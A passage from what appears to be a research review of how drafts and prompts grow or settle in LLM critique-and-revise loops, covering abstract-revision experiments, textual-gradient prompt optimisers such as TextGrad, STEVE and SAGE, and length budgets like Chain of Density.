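If the first draft made 10 distinct claims and the last makes 14, density falls from 5 claims per 100 words to 2.8. The loop added 298 words but only four claims, or about one claim per 75 words, compared with one per 20 in the first draft. The added sentences might be examples that readers need, but they are the first ones to try deleting to see whether they are.

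Edit distance shows growth less clearly. For simplicity, assume it is counted in words and divided by the length of the new draft. If each round only inserts words, 20 percent growth produces a distance of 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, every time. But if the loop adds a fixed 40 words per round to a text that began at 200, the distance falls from 40/240 in the first round to 40/280 in the second and 40/480 in the seventh, while the text keeps growing by the same amount. A falling edit distance shows that a text has settled only if the distance falls nearly to zero or the word count has levelled off too.

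### Abstracts that settled within a few rounds

Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, over ten rounds. In each round, the model saw only the paper's title, the current abstract and the same prompt. The researchers ran the experiment once at the default temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and once at temperature zero. They also ran 15 abstracts from ICML 2020 at temperature zero, in case the recent abstracts settled quickly because models had already helped to write them.

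An abstract counted as stable once two revisions in a row had an edit distance below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3 percent. Every abstract met this test. The table gives the average number of rounds before the abstracts became stable and before the model first returned a draft unchanged.

| Abstracts | Rounds until stable | Rounds until first unchanged draft | Unchanged in the tenth round |
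|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, default temperature | 2.42 | 4.66 | 56% |
| 2025, temperature zero | 1.38 | 2.60 | 92% |
| 2020, temperature zero | 1.67 | 3.00 | 80% |

A draft that came back unchanged could still change in a later round. At the default temperature, 94 percent of the abstracts came back unchanged at least once, yet 44 percent changed again in the tenth round. These late changes were tiny, with an average edit distance of 0.0055 over all the abstracts. Wu and colleagues describe changes at this stage as minor edits to punctuation, hyphenation and phrasing.

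Although the researchers tracked word counts, the paper doesn't report them, so it doesn't say whether the abstracts ended up longer or shorter. The edit distances do set a limit. Making a text 50 characters longer takes at least 50 edits, so a revision with distance $\Delta$ can multiply the length by at most $1/(1-\Delta)$. For the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average distance in each round:

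$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070$$

Multiplying the limits for all ten rounds gives

$$\frac{L_{10}}{L_0} \le \prod_{t=0}^{9} \frac{1}{1-\Delta_t} \approx 1.19$$

An abstract with average distances could therefore have grown by at most about 19 percent over ten rounds, and only if every edit was an insertion. It probably grew much less, and may have shrunk, because the prompt asked for concise writing. The text in the worked example grows by more than 19 percent in one round.

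There is also weak evidence that the abstracts improved. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts revised at temperature zero, and chose the tenth revision every time. The average conciseness score it gave rose from 3.9 out of 5 for the originals to 4.2 for the first revisions and 5.0 for the tenth. The second increase is odd, because most abstracts at temperature zero had nearly stopped changing after the first revision or two. Gemini may have favoured the latest version if it saw them in chronological order, and no human readers checked its choices.

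### Why these abstracts were likely to settle

The prompt told GPT-5.5 not to add information, remove important information or change the meaning. It also said to avoid needless paraphrase and to leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as it could be. Under those rules, the model could do little to a polished abstract except tighten its wording, and there is soon nothing left to tighten.

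The loop also had no separate critic, so GPT-5.5 could return the draft unchanged. A reviser who receives a list of faults has to respond to it, and most of the model critics that Rashkin and colleagues tested rarely passed a text without criticism.

Wu and colleagues capped the output at 700 tokens, but this probably mattered less. A 200-word abstract is perhaps 270 tokens, so it could have doubled in length without reaching the cap.

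The experiment combined all these features, so it can't show which of them kept the abstracts stable. The researchers warn that longer documents, creative writing and other models may behave differently.

### The Mirror Loop experiment

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three smaller models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) criticise and improve their own answers over ten rounds. The 144 revision sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the models worked only from their previous answer and were not supposed to add information. The other half differed only in having one outside check at the third round, such as a calculation or a fact check.

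Without the check, the average edit distance fell by 55 percent between the first two rounds and rounds six and seven.

| Model | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 6–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 | 0.071 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 |
| All three | 0.193 | 0.087 |

These distances alone don't rule out steady growth. If a 200-word answer gained 40 words every round, its average distance would fall from 0.155 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The evidence against growth is DeVilling's statement, made without figures, that length remained stable. In a separate summary, *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, DeVilling says length "stays roughly flat".

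If that is right, Gemini 2.0 Flash was still changing about a sixth of its text per round without making it longer. By then, few of its three-word sequences were new, so it may have been switching between phrasings it had already used. Detecting this requires comparing each draft with all the earlier ones, not just the previous one. Despite the rewriting, accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly.

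The outside check increased the amount of rewriting. Edit distance rose 28 percent, from 0.148 in the second round to 0.190 in the fourth. This suggests a loop that keeps receiving new facts or test results will settle more slowly than one in which the model only rereads its own text. DeVilling doesn't report whether the check made the answers longer.

### Models and students revising the same essays

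*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares revisions by language models with revisions by people. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had received feedback from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with several sets of instructions. Each model revised each draft once, so the study measures how much a draft changes in one revision, not how it grows over many rounds.

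The paper gives no average lengths but reprints some of the essays in full. The table gives approximate word counts for two of them.

| Version | Essay about a car crash | Essay about distracted drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Student's first draft | 410 | 400 |
| Student's revision | 550 | 560 |
| GPT-5 mini, general revision | 520 | 710 |
| GPT-5 mini, "minimal" revision | 320 | 330 |
| GPT-5 mini, grammar only | 340 | more than 440 |

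Both students made their essays at least a third longer. Growth after feedback is therefore not unique to models, and a fair test of a model reviser needs a human reviser for comparison. Under the general instruction, GPT-5 mini added less than the student did to the first essay and much more to the second. It expanded a third essay to more than 800 words, about twice the length of the first drafts in the table. These essays are examples, and the averages for all 86 may differ.

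Abdulhai and colleagues describe the "minimal" condition as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt was "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is a request for a full rewrite. GPT-5 mini still cut about a fifth of the words from both essays.

Length was a poor measure of how much an essay had changed. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the word frequencies of each revision with those of the first draft, on a scale where 0 means identical. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and "minimal" revisions averaged between 0.57 and 0.62, depending on the model. Even the "minimal" revisions used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns, whereas the students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. The researchers report that meaning shifted too,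 generally most when they asked the models to expand or complete an essay.

The essay about the car crash also shows why claim counts should exclude invented details. The student's draft did not say what had caused the crash. GPT-5 mini's general revision blamed poor road conditions, impaired judgement and a lapse of attention, and changed the slippery road to an icy one. Counting these as new claims would make the revision look denser in content, although it was less reliable than the draft.

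Other studies of single revisions find that models often shorten text. In *CLEAR* (2025), models that rewrote arguments shortened them by between 5 and 37 percent on average in most of the collections tested, but lengthened those in the Microtext collection by about 40 percent. The Microtext arguments are only a few sentences long, which fits the soup experiment, where models added most to the shortest recipes. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), researchers told models to keep human-written solutions intact and only insert material, yet the solutions got shorter on average. The researchers attribute this to the models removing repetition.

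### Loops with a separate critic

Few published experiments use a separate critic over several rounds and also record length, so growth has been measured least in the design most likely to produce a ratchet in prose. Two studies offer indirect evidence.

*SummIt* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) used one copy of ChatGPT to write summaries of news articles and another to criticise them. The critic could only ask the writer to add information, remove it, rephrase it, shorten the summary, or change nothing. Its prompt set no word limit but told it to keep the summary short. Even so, human readers rated the revised summaries slightly less concise than ChatGPT's single attempts, at 3.84 against 3.92 out of 5 on one set of articles and 3.72 against 3.87 on another. The differences are small, and readers still preferred the revised summaries overall.

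The researchers also removed each option in turn and had ChatGPT score the results out of 5. The full system scored 4.33. The score fell to 3.55 without the option to shorten, to 3.64 without the option to remove information, and to 3.98 without the option to add. By ChatGPT's scores, the two kinds of cut improved these summaries more than additions did, though no independent judge confirmed that ranking.

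The critic kept suggesting changes even as fewer of the edits helped. Human annotators found that about 90 percent of edits followed its suggestions, but they judged only 50 to 60 percent beneficial from the second round on, and that share kept falling. A loop with a critic like this won't stop unless the critic's prompt or a stopping rule forces it to.

The other evidence is an essay that Pan and colleagues print in full after each round of their experiment. In it, a student describes learning that a leader should inspire people, not force them. After the first revision, the last paragraph had 58 words and ended with a joke. The critic then asked for deeper reflection on the wider implications, and the reviser added two 20-word sentences about trust and leadership style. In the third round, the critic only praised the text, and it did not change. In the fourth, the critic asked for more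 detail and reflection, and the reviser added another 47 words about "leadership philosophy" and empathy and cut the joke.

The last paragraph had grown to 132 words, more than twice as long as it was after the first revision. Most of the new material restates the lesson that a leader should inspire people, which the student had already stated in one sentence. The reviser removed only one line, probably the liveliest in the paragraph. In the next round the critic gave higher scores for depth and detail. This is what a ratchet would look like in prose, but it is a single essay, and Pan and colleagues don't report lengths for the others.

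### Which loops grow and which settle

The most important factor seems to be whether the instructions allow new material. Both loops with evidence of settling had instructions not to add information, though they used different models and kinds of text. When the content is fixed, a model that has made the improvements it can find has little left to do except reword.

Text is more likely to grow in a loop when the critique calls for depth, detail or explanation, since a draft can always include more of these. The essay from Pan and colleagues grew when the critique called for more and stayed about the same length when it didn't. Growth is also more likely when the first draft is thin or new feedback keeps arriving, although some of that growth will be useful, as the students' revisions suggest. Including brevity among the criteria can shorten the text, as in Refine-n-Judge.

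The evidence for settling is stronger than the evidence for growth. Wu and colleagues followed every abstract for ten rounds, while the evidence for growth in prose comes from single revisions, small differences in ratings and one printed essay. A direct test would use the same abstracts and separately vary whether a critic comments on each draft and whether the reviser may add information. Counting words and claims after every round would show which of the two makes text grow, and how much of the growth is padding.

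## Instruction growth in prompt optimisers that learn from written criticism

A prompt optimiser is a program that searches for a better prompt by testing versions on examples. Many are critique-and-revise loops, in which a model reads the mistakes made under a prompt and writes a criticism, which researchers call a textual gradient, to guide the next rewrite. Unlike a loop that revises essays, an optimiser scores each version, so its scores can show whether a longer prompt works better.

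### One round of the optimiser

Take a prompt for answering questions from a set of supplied passages. A typical round has six steps:

1. A model answers a batch of training questions under the current prompt.
2. A program marks the answers and collects the failures. In one of them, the model wrote "about 100" where the correct answer was "100".
3. A critic explains the failures, perhaps noting that the model copies qualifiers along with numbers.
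4. A reviser reads the prompt and the criticism and writes one or more new prompts, which now include a rule to give numbers as digits only.
5. The program tests the new prompts on examples.
6. The best prompt goes into the next round.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEVE*, describe the middle of the round as three calls to a model. In slightly simplified notation:

$$y = M_{\text{executor}}(p_t, x), \qquad g_t = M_{\text{evaluator}}(p_t, x, y, y^*), \qquad p_{t+1} = M_{\text{optimizer}}(p_t, g_t)$$

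Here $p_t$ is the current prompt, $x$ a question, $y$ the model's answer, $y^*$ the correct answer and $g_t$ the criticism. The evaluator is the critic, the optimizer is the reviser, and the test in steps 5 and 6 is the judge.

The best-known optimisers differ mainly in how many prompts they try and which ones they keep. ProTeGi (Pryzant et al., 2023) was the first to treat written feedback as a gradient. It uses beam search, keeping several good prompts at a time and writing variations on each, and it gives more test runs to the variations that look promising.

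TextGrad, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, usually writes one new prompt per round and can go back to an earlier version if the validation score falls. It can also pass criticism backwards through a system with several model calls, so that a bad final answer leads to a change in the prompt for an earlier call.

GEPA, by Agrawal and colleagues, keeps a pool of prompts that each do best on some of the examples. It picks one from the pool and has a model rewrite it after reading a record of what went wrong. A prompt with a rule for an unusual case can therefore survive even if its average score isn't the highest.

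None of these differences concerns length. Xu and colleagues built their method on TextGrad, and their evaluator prompt includes the line "Our only goal is to improve the above metric, and nothing else." That instruction does not direct the critic to mention a surplus rule unless the rule lowers the score.

### Why failures lead to new rules

Suppose a prompt contains a rule $d$ that makes no difference, so the model gives the same answers with or without it. Write $F(D)$ for the training examples that the model gets wrong under prompt $D$. Then

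$$F(D) = F(D \setminus \{d\})$$

The critic gets the same failures whether or not the prompt contains $d$, so the failures can't reveal that $d$ is unnecessary.

The critic in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026) receives the question, the correct answer, and the model's answer, confidence and reasoning, but not the prompt, so it could not identify a surplus rule even if asked. TextGrad's critic does receive the prompt and might notice that two rules are duplicates, but only by reading the prompt, because nothing in the failures indicates the duplication.

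A harmful rule causes failures that the critic can trace, but the remedy may still be more text. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026) prints feedback on a prompt for algebra problems that had led the model to answer −1 instead of 1. The critic's feedback gave a possible cause, which was that the prompt's many formatting rules were drawing attention away from the mathematics. It made four suggestions, including a statement that correctness was the "ABSOLUTE PRIMARY DIRECTIVE" and an order to double-check every step. All four would add or strengthen wording, and none would cut the formatting rules. This single example doesn't show how often critics respond this way.

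Learning from successes does not solve the problem. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, every answer in a small batch was correct, and the critic's response was that no feedback was needed. That would have been a good time to try a shorter prompt, but the procedure has no step for doing so.

Xu and colleagues found that criticism of correct answers could make a prompt worse. In one example, the starting prompt had 74.1 percent accuracy. A revision based on a failure raised accuracy to 88.9 percent, while a revision based on a correct answer lowered it to 38.5 percent. The effect was much smaller over full runs on three tasks. Runs that used only correct answers ended within two points of the starting prompt, slightly above it on one task and below it on the other two. These results give designers a good reason to use only failures, but the loop then receives feedback only on what is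 going wrong.

Persistent failures may make the prompt grow further. If a rule doesn't fix the problem it was written for, the problem recurs in the next round and the critic proposes another addition. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the longest-lasting failures were task-specific reasoning errors, and they suspect that prompting alone can't fix some of them. Unless the reviser removes the earlier rules, the prompt accumulates several for the same unsolved problem.

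### How the test treats a deletion

Optimisers commonly accept a new prompt only if it scores higher than the current one. As in genetic programming, they therefore reject a cut that leaves the score unchanged. This limits how much the test can offset instruction growth, even if revisers sometimes propose cuts.

STEVE's test illustrates this. In each round, Xu and colleagues sample four questions that the current prompt gets wrong, and 20 from a fixed pool that the starting prompt got right. They score each candidate as

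$$\text{score} = \text{improvement} - \lambda_t \max(0, \text{regression}), \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1t$$

Improvement is the gain in accuracy on the four hard questions, and regression is the loss on the other 20. A candidate needs a score above zero.

Fixing one hard question adds 1/4, or 0.25, to the score. In the first round, when $t = 0$, breaking one of the 20 easier questions subtracts 1.5 × 1/20, or 0.075. A new rule that fixes one hard question can therefore break three easier ones and still pass. By the twelfth round, when $\lambda_t$ is 2.6, it can break only one. A deletion that changes no answers scores zero and fails in every round.

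The test accepts a deletion that fixes a hard question, so a rule that causes visible mistakes can be removed. It also blocks many harmful additions. But it can't clear out rules that only make the prompt longer.

### Growth after the scores level off

In Reflective Prompt Tuning, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told the reviser to avoid redundancy and to prefer revising, merging, deleting or reorganising rules over adding broad new ones. In each round, the program ran the prompt on the whole training set, grouped the failures into recurring types and gave the reviser a report on the main types, along with the reports from earlier rounds.

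Prompts still tended to grow on all three tasks. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, most of the improvement came early, and the prompt kept growing while the score stayed about the same. On Formula, a set of financial calculations, the score jumped after the first revisions and then mostly levelled off as the prompt got longer. On a set of maths problems, the score rose overall but fluctuated, and some later prompts did worse than shorter earlier ones. The researchers plot the prompt lengths but don't list them.

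The paper prints one prompt before and after optimisation. The starting prompt for HotPotQA has about 75 words and the selected one about 560. With GPT-5 as the reviser and GPT-4.1 answering the questions, accuracy rose from 55.5 to 68.4 percent, so much of the new text was probably useful. The new rules are specific, such as returning only the year when a question asks for a year and the passage gives a full date. But the instruction to give the shortest possible answer appears three times, in the rule about extracting answers, in a final checklist, and in the description of the output. Many rules contain an exception, such as "unless explicitly requested". Some of these exceptions may be repairs to earlier rules, though the paper doesn't show the versions in between.

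The plateaus are fairly direct evidence of bloat. If an early prompt scores as well as a later one, going back to it removes everything added since without lowering the measured score. But each score came from at most 300 questions, with a standard error of nearly three points at 68 percent accuracy. A few of the later rules might help slightly or cover cases these questions didn't include.

Xu and colleagues saw a steeper decline when they removed STEVE's test and kept revising from failures. In one example, accuracy rose to 88.9 percent, then fell to 73.2 percent by the twelfth step, when the prompt had more than 1,000 tokens. In another example, with the test in place, the final prompt had about 300 tokens and reached 95.1 percent accuracy.

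These examples exaggerate the average effect. The table gives accuracy over full runs, with GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4o as critic and reviser.

| Task | Starting prompt | STEVE without its test | STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 76.3% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 88.7% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| Counting objects | 77.9% | 92.2% | 95.7% |

Removing the test lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.5 points, though the untested prompts still scored higher than the starting ones. Each task had 100 test questions, so differences that small could be partly due to chance. Both versions also selected their final prompt by its score on separate validation questions, which limits the damage from a bad last round.

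The paper prints an overgrown prompt for the yes-or-no questions, which at about 480 words is roughly 15 times as long as the starting prompt. One rule, presumably added after a single failed question, defines a "project" as including TV shows, films, specials and spin-offs. Others require the model to consult a second model and check its conclusion against a known correct answer, neither of which it could do in this test. The prompt also calls for a probability when the model is unsure, but later requires definitive language. Besides lengthening the prompt, the reviser replaced the original instruction to reason before answering with an instruction to begin with the answer.

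Showing the critic more failures at once doesn't reliably produce tidier feedback. Ding and colleagues ran TextGrad on algebra problems, where prompts reached up to 2,000 tokens, and compared criticism based on 5, 10 and 100 examples. With five, the feedback was short and sometimes empty. With 100, it became a long list of separate changes, some repeated from earlier rounds. It also reversed itself, recommending more detailed working in the second and fourth rounds and criticising verbosity in the sixth. A reviser that tries to follow all of this feedback may keep both instructions and add a condition for when each applies.

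Skills, the instruction files that agents write for themselves, grow in a similar way. In *SkillZip*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe agents that append a warning when a tool fails and an example when an answer has the wrong format. They plot the length of a coding agent's skills on several benchmarks and report that it can keep rising after new content has largely levelled off. They attribute most of the extra length to repetition. For example, a rule against overwriting the source file might appear in the introduction, in three branches of the procedure and again in an example. A later section covers their method for compressing these files.

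### SAGE's instructions to keep rules and avoid bloat

In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of improving a prompt. In the simplest, a model receives the current prompt and a summary of its errors, then writes varied rewrites. Zhu and colleagues call this a random search, though the error summary gives it some direction. The second, a genetic algorithm, also combines pairs of prompts. The third is SAGE, in which several agents write and run code to find patterns in the failures, check how common each pattern is, and then propose a fix. All three methods produce three candidates per round for ten rounds and adopt one only if it beats the current prompt.

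SAGE tells its reviser to "keep all existing rules from the parent prompt intact" and also to avoid bloat, because "every sentence should earn its place". These instructions are in tension. A reviser that followed both could be selective about what it added, but it could never remove a rule that was no longer useful. The first instruction is also easier to check, since a missing rule is visible, whereas checking the second would require deleting sentences and running tests, which the reviser isn't asked to do. The other two strategies allowed complete restructuring.

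Zhu and colleagues report lengths for FiNER, which involves assigning financial terms to fine-grained categories, and AppWorld, which involves completing multi-step tasks across everyday apps. The lengths below are approximate.

| Strategy | FiNER prompt | FiNER test accuracy | AppWorld prompt | AppWorld test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 12,000 tokens | 76.5% | 1,500 tokens | 79.2% |
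| Genetic algorithm | 3,000 tokens | 76.2% | 3,000 tokens | 79.8% |
| Random search | 3,000 tokens | 77.5% | over 1,500 tokens | 78.0% |
| No optimisation | – | 70.7% | – | 63.7% |

On FiNER, SAGE kept adding rules for telling similar categories apart. It reached the highest accuracy on the training examples but not on the test examples, and Zhu and colleagues blame the uncontrolled growth for what they call poor transfer. The test scores hardly support a description that strong. SAGE finished one point behind the random search, about four of the 441 test examples, and slightly ahead of the genetic algorithm. The prompt they tested was also the one with the best validation score, which may not have been the longest. The clearer problem is that SAGE's prompt was about four times as long and did no better.

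The same instructions produced the shortest prompts on AppWorld, with a score within about one task of the genetic algorithm's. So an instruction to keep every rule doesn't cause endless growth by itself. One explanation is that growth also requires a steady supply of failures that separate rules can fix. FiNER had 1,000 training examples and many categories to confuse, while AppWorld had 90 training tasks. Zhu and colleagues credit SAGE's analysis, which they say located the fault precisely enough for a short fix. Both explanations are plausible, and removing the instruction to keep all rules could test how much it contributes.

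Zhu and colleagues' use of SAGE on a mental-health chatbot shows how an ineffective change can pass even a large test. Over eight cycles, they tried revised prompts on real users for about 48 hours at a time and promoted the version with the biggest measured gain in users returning the next day, provided it passed safety checks. They promoted seven changes, but only two were statistically convincing on their own. The measured gains add up to 29.4 percent, which they reduce to 13.2 percent to allow for having picked the luckiest results.

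The same correction can estimate how many of the seven promoted changes were mistakes. It gives each change an adjusted effect and a margin of uncertainty, which together imply a probability that the true effect was negative. These probabilities range from about 4 to 26 percent and add up to almost exactly one, so under this model about one of the changes probably made things worse. Each cycle starts from the last promoted prompt, so a bad change stays until a later analysis identifies it as a problem.

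### Whether longer prompts do harm

One reason to expect harm is that a model has more rules to break. If it follows each rule 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of 10 rules in 82 percent of responses:

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82, \qquad 0.98^{39} \approx 0.45$$

With 39 rules, the median in Chakrabarti's instruction files, that figure falls to 45 percent even if the rules don't interfere with one another. If each new rule also lowers compliance with the others, as Chakrabarti assumes, it falls faster.

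Length itself may hurt performance. Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Du and colleagues titled *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. But the evidence on instruction files is weaker. Removing unnecessary rules barely changed compliance in Chakrabarti's very short prompts, and the experiment with 1,650 agent sessions mentioned earlier found no significant effect of file length.

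The calculation also assumes that every rule applies to every response. Length limits and required formats usually do, but a rule for distinguishing two financial categories matters only when one of them comes up. This may be why SAGE's 12,000-token prompt did no obvious damage on FiNER. A prompt with 12,000 tokens of general style rules could have quite a different effect.

In the paper that introduced ACE, Zhang and colleagues argue instead that models benefit from detailed notes and that repeated summarising gradually removes the details. Their main example is the drastic rewrite described earlier, after which an agent's accuracy on AppWorld fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent. Zhu and colleagues put the base model's score without any notes at 63.7 percent, so the agent scored only three points above that with the full notes and 6.6 points below it with the short summary.

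That example is good evidence against replacing notes with an untested summary. It is weaker evidence against careful cutting, because the rewrite removed more than 99 percent of the text at once and nobody tested a version with, for example, half the notes. A loop that compared scores before accepting the rewrite would probably have rejected it.

Results from other researchers do support accumulation on some tasks. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared ACE with their own method, Reflective Prompt Tuning, which rewrites the prompt itself, using four different models as reviser. On Formula, ACE scored between 83.0 and 85.5 percent with all four, while Reflective Prompt Tuning scored 84.0 percent with GPT-5 but only 73.5 to 74.0 percent with the others. On the maths problems, Reflective Prompt Tuning scored higher with every reviser, at 64.9 to 70.5 against ACE's 56.6 to 64.9, although it also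 started from a better prompt. A likely reason for the difference is that financial reporting has many separate conventions to record, whereas in mathematics a few good habits of checking help a lot.

Full rewriting can keep this knowledge. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, ACE scored 85.0 percent on Formula, up from 67.5 percent for the unaided model. The random search and the genetic algorithm, which could restructure the whole prompt as long as the new version scored higher, both reached 85.5. SAGE, whose reviser had to keep the existing rules, reached 86.5. The comparison is not fully controlled, because Zhu and colleagues fixed the reviser (Claude Sonnet 4.6) only for their own strategies.

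Bai and colleagues argue that a warning an agent added to a skill file after one serious failure may be essential, even if it seldom applies, and that the text to remove is the third or fourth copy of the same rule. On that view, a file can contain a great deal of both knowledge and bloat.

None of these studies establishes how much harm growth does, because none removed the surplus rules from an overgrown prompt and tested it again. When accuracy falls as a prompt grows, the cause may be the prompt's length, a few bad rules, or the loss of an instruction, such as the one to reason before answering. There is stronger evidence that much of the late growth brings no benefit.

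### Where the comparison with gradients breaks down

In ordinary machine learning, a gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each of a model's parameters would affect its error. Training adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Written criticism, or a "textual gradient", is similar because it responds to errors and suggests a change, but Melcer and colleagues argued in 2025 that the comparison is flawed. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of that work, textual gradients don't behave like real ones, and the improvements come from trying different prompts and keeping those that pass a test.

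Zhu and colleagues' results fit that description. SAGE's detailed diagnosis averaged 80.7 percent across the three benchmarks, the genetic algorithm 80.5 and the random search 80.3. If criticism worked as a gradient, SAGE's much more careful criticism should have helped more. But all three strategies received information about errors, so this doesn't show that criticism is useless. In Xu and colleagues' tests, drawing criticism only from failures instead of from all examples raised accuracy on the counting task from 87.1 to 95.7 percent.

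Averaging a real gradient over more examples makes it more accurate, but when Ding and colleagues gave the critic all the training examples at once, accuracy rose until there were about 50 examples and then fell. Smaller batches let them use more data, but the prompts didn't settle steadily at any batch size. With batches of five, validation scores varied by more than 20 points across rounds.

Returning to the best prompt so far did not reliably help either. Across six tasks, TextGrad averaged 72.4 percent when it went back to the best earlier prompt and 73.0 percent when it did not. Ding and colleagues think that always going back to the best prompt stops the search from finding a better one.

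The comparison with ordinary training is most misleading about growth. Ordinary training adjusts a fixed set of parameters and can lower a value as easily as raise it. A textual gradient can add a new rule each time, and the failures that prompted it are seldom a reason to remove an old one. Many training methods also include a penalty that pulls unneeded parameters towards zero. A prompt optimiser has nothing equivalent unless its designer adds a penalty for length or a step that tries deleting rules.

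## Length budgets and limits on edits

When an optimiser compares prompts only by their scores, removing a rule that has no effect does not improve the score. One remedy is to cap the text's length or penalise each word. Some systems instead cap the number of edits per round, but the text can still grow from round to round.

### What a ceiling changes

Without a length limit, a new rule only has to raise the score. Once the text reaches its limit, the rule has to add more to the score than is lost by cutting text to make room for it. Suppose a prompt is at its limit of 200 words, and a new 30-word rule would add two points. If cutting the least useful 30 words loses half a point, the swap gains 1.5 points. If cutting any 30 words loses at least three points, the swap lowers the score by at least one point, and the new rule should stay out even though it is useful.

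A judge can test a swap by comparing the old prompt with the new one, without measuring the addition and the cut separately. But the reviser still has to guess which words to remove, and a judge that misses omissions may approve a bad swap.

A ceiling also does nothing until the text reaches it. Useless rules can still accumulate below the limit.

### Ceilings and prices can lead to different texts

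With a hard ceiling of $B$ tokens, the aim is to find the text $D$ that achieves

$$\max_D \ \text{score}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |D| \le B$$

The penalised form has no ceiling but subtracts a price, $\lambda$, for every token:

$$\max_D \ \left[\text{score}(D) - \lambda |D|\right]$$

The table shows three prompts with their scores before and after two possible prices.

| Prompt | Tokens | Score | At 1 point per 100 tokens | At 5 points per 100 tokens |
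|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 70 | 69 | 65 |
| Medium | 300 | 74 | 71 | 59 |
| Long | 500 | 82 | 77 | 57 |

Under a limit of 400 tokens, the medium prompt wins because the long one doesn't fit. Under a length penalty, the long prompt wins when the penalty is low and the short one wins when it is high. No penalty makes the medium prompt win, because it beats the short prompt only below 2 points per 100 tokens and the long prompt only above 4. The second 200 tokens add more points than the first 200. If they added fewer, some penalty would favour the medium prompt.

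A length penalty breaks ties in favour of the shorter text. At 1 point per 100 tokens, deleting a useless 20-token rule raises the penalised score by 0.2 points. Noise can easily hide a gain that small, since one changed answer on a 30-item test moves the score by 3.3 points.

It is also hard to know what price to set. Research on training models to reason in fewer words has studied this problem. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows that, under a fixed price, the best length $L$ is the one at which another token adds exactly as much accuracy as it costs:

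$$\frac{d\,\text{Acc}(L)}{dL} = \lambda$$

Accuracy is still rising at that point, so a fixed length penalty sacrifices some of it. The paper proposes rewarding length at first and penalizing it only once accuracy levels off. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) warns that a large penalty can make a model's answers short and wrong, while a small one may barely shorten them.

*DLER* (2025) found that truncation, the simplest length penalty used in training, did as well as or better than more elaborate ones. That finding may not carry over to editing, because a model in training can learn to finish before the cut-off, while truncating a finished prompt would drop whichever rules came last.

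### Adding facts at constant length

In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) applied a length budget to prose with a summarisation method called Chain of Density. (This is Griffin Adams, not the Adams who ran the Lego experiments.) The researchers gave GPT-4 a news article and a single prompt that asked for five successive summaries. The first had to be about 80 words long and deliberately vague, with filler such as "this article discusses".

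For each later summary, GPT-4 first listed one to three relevant entities, such as people or places, that the previous version had left out, then worked them into a new summary of the same length. Its instructions were to make room by merging and tightening sentences and cutting empty phrases, to add fewer entities if that didn't free enough space, and never to drop an entity it had already included.

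The researchers ran this on 100 articles. Four of the researchers then read each article's five summaries in random order and picked the best.

| Summary | Tokens | Entities | Entities per 100 tokens | First-place votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 8.3% |
| Second | 67 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 30.8% |
| Third | 67 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 23.0% |
| Fourth | 69 | 10.8 | 15.8 | 22.5% |
| Fifth | 72 | 12.1 | 16.7 | 15.5% |
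| Written by people | 60 | 8.8 | 15.1 | – |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 70 | 8.5 | 12.2 | – |

The number of entities nearly doubled while the length stayed about the same. The second summary got the most votes, although 61 percent of votes went to the third or later. Adams and colleagues write that the first summary was the favourite of three of the four readers, but the percentages they quote belong to the second. The readers rarely agreed on individual articles. Their agreement score was 0.112, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

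The first summary did poorly partly because the prompt asked for padding. The result shows that these readers disliked filler, but not that an ordinary draft contains as much of it.

Once the filler was gone, adding facts made the summaries harder to follow. GPT-4's own coherence ratings fell from 4.96 out of 5 for the first summary to 4.61 for the fifth. In one example, about a cyberattack on a French television network, GPT-4 added the network's worldwide reach and the name of a partner organisation. It made room by squeezing the attack and the director who confirmed it into one awkward phrase, and readers preferred the earlier version.

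Chain of Density held the word count steady but kept an add-only ratchet for facts. GPT-4 was not allowed to replace a minor fact with a more important one, so the experiment tested whether new facts were worth more than filler and smooth phrasing, but not whether they were worth more than facts already in the summary.

GPT-4 lost some details anyway. In the paper's main example, about a collision between two racing drivers, the third summary no longer mentions that they were competing for 13th place. The fifth omits which parts of the cars were damaged. A loop with a word limit should therefore check for lost details even when its instructions forbid losing them.

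### A length limit on GEPA

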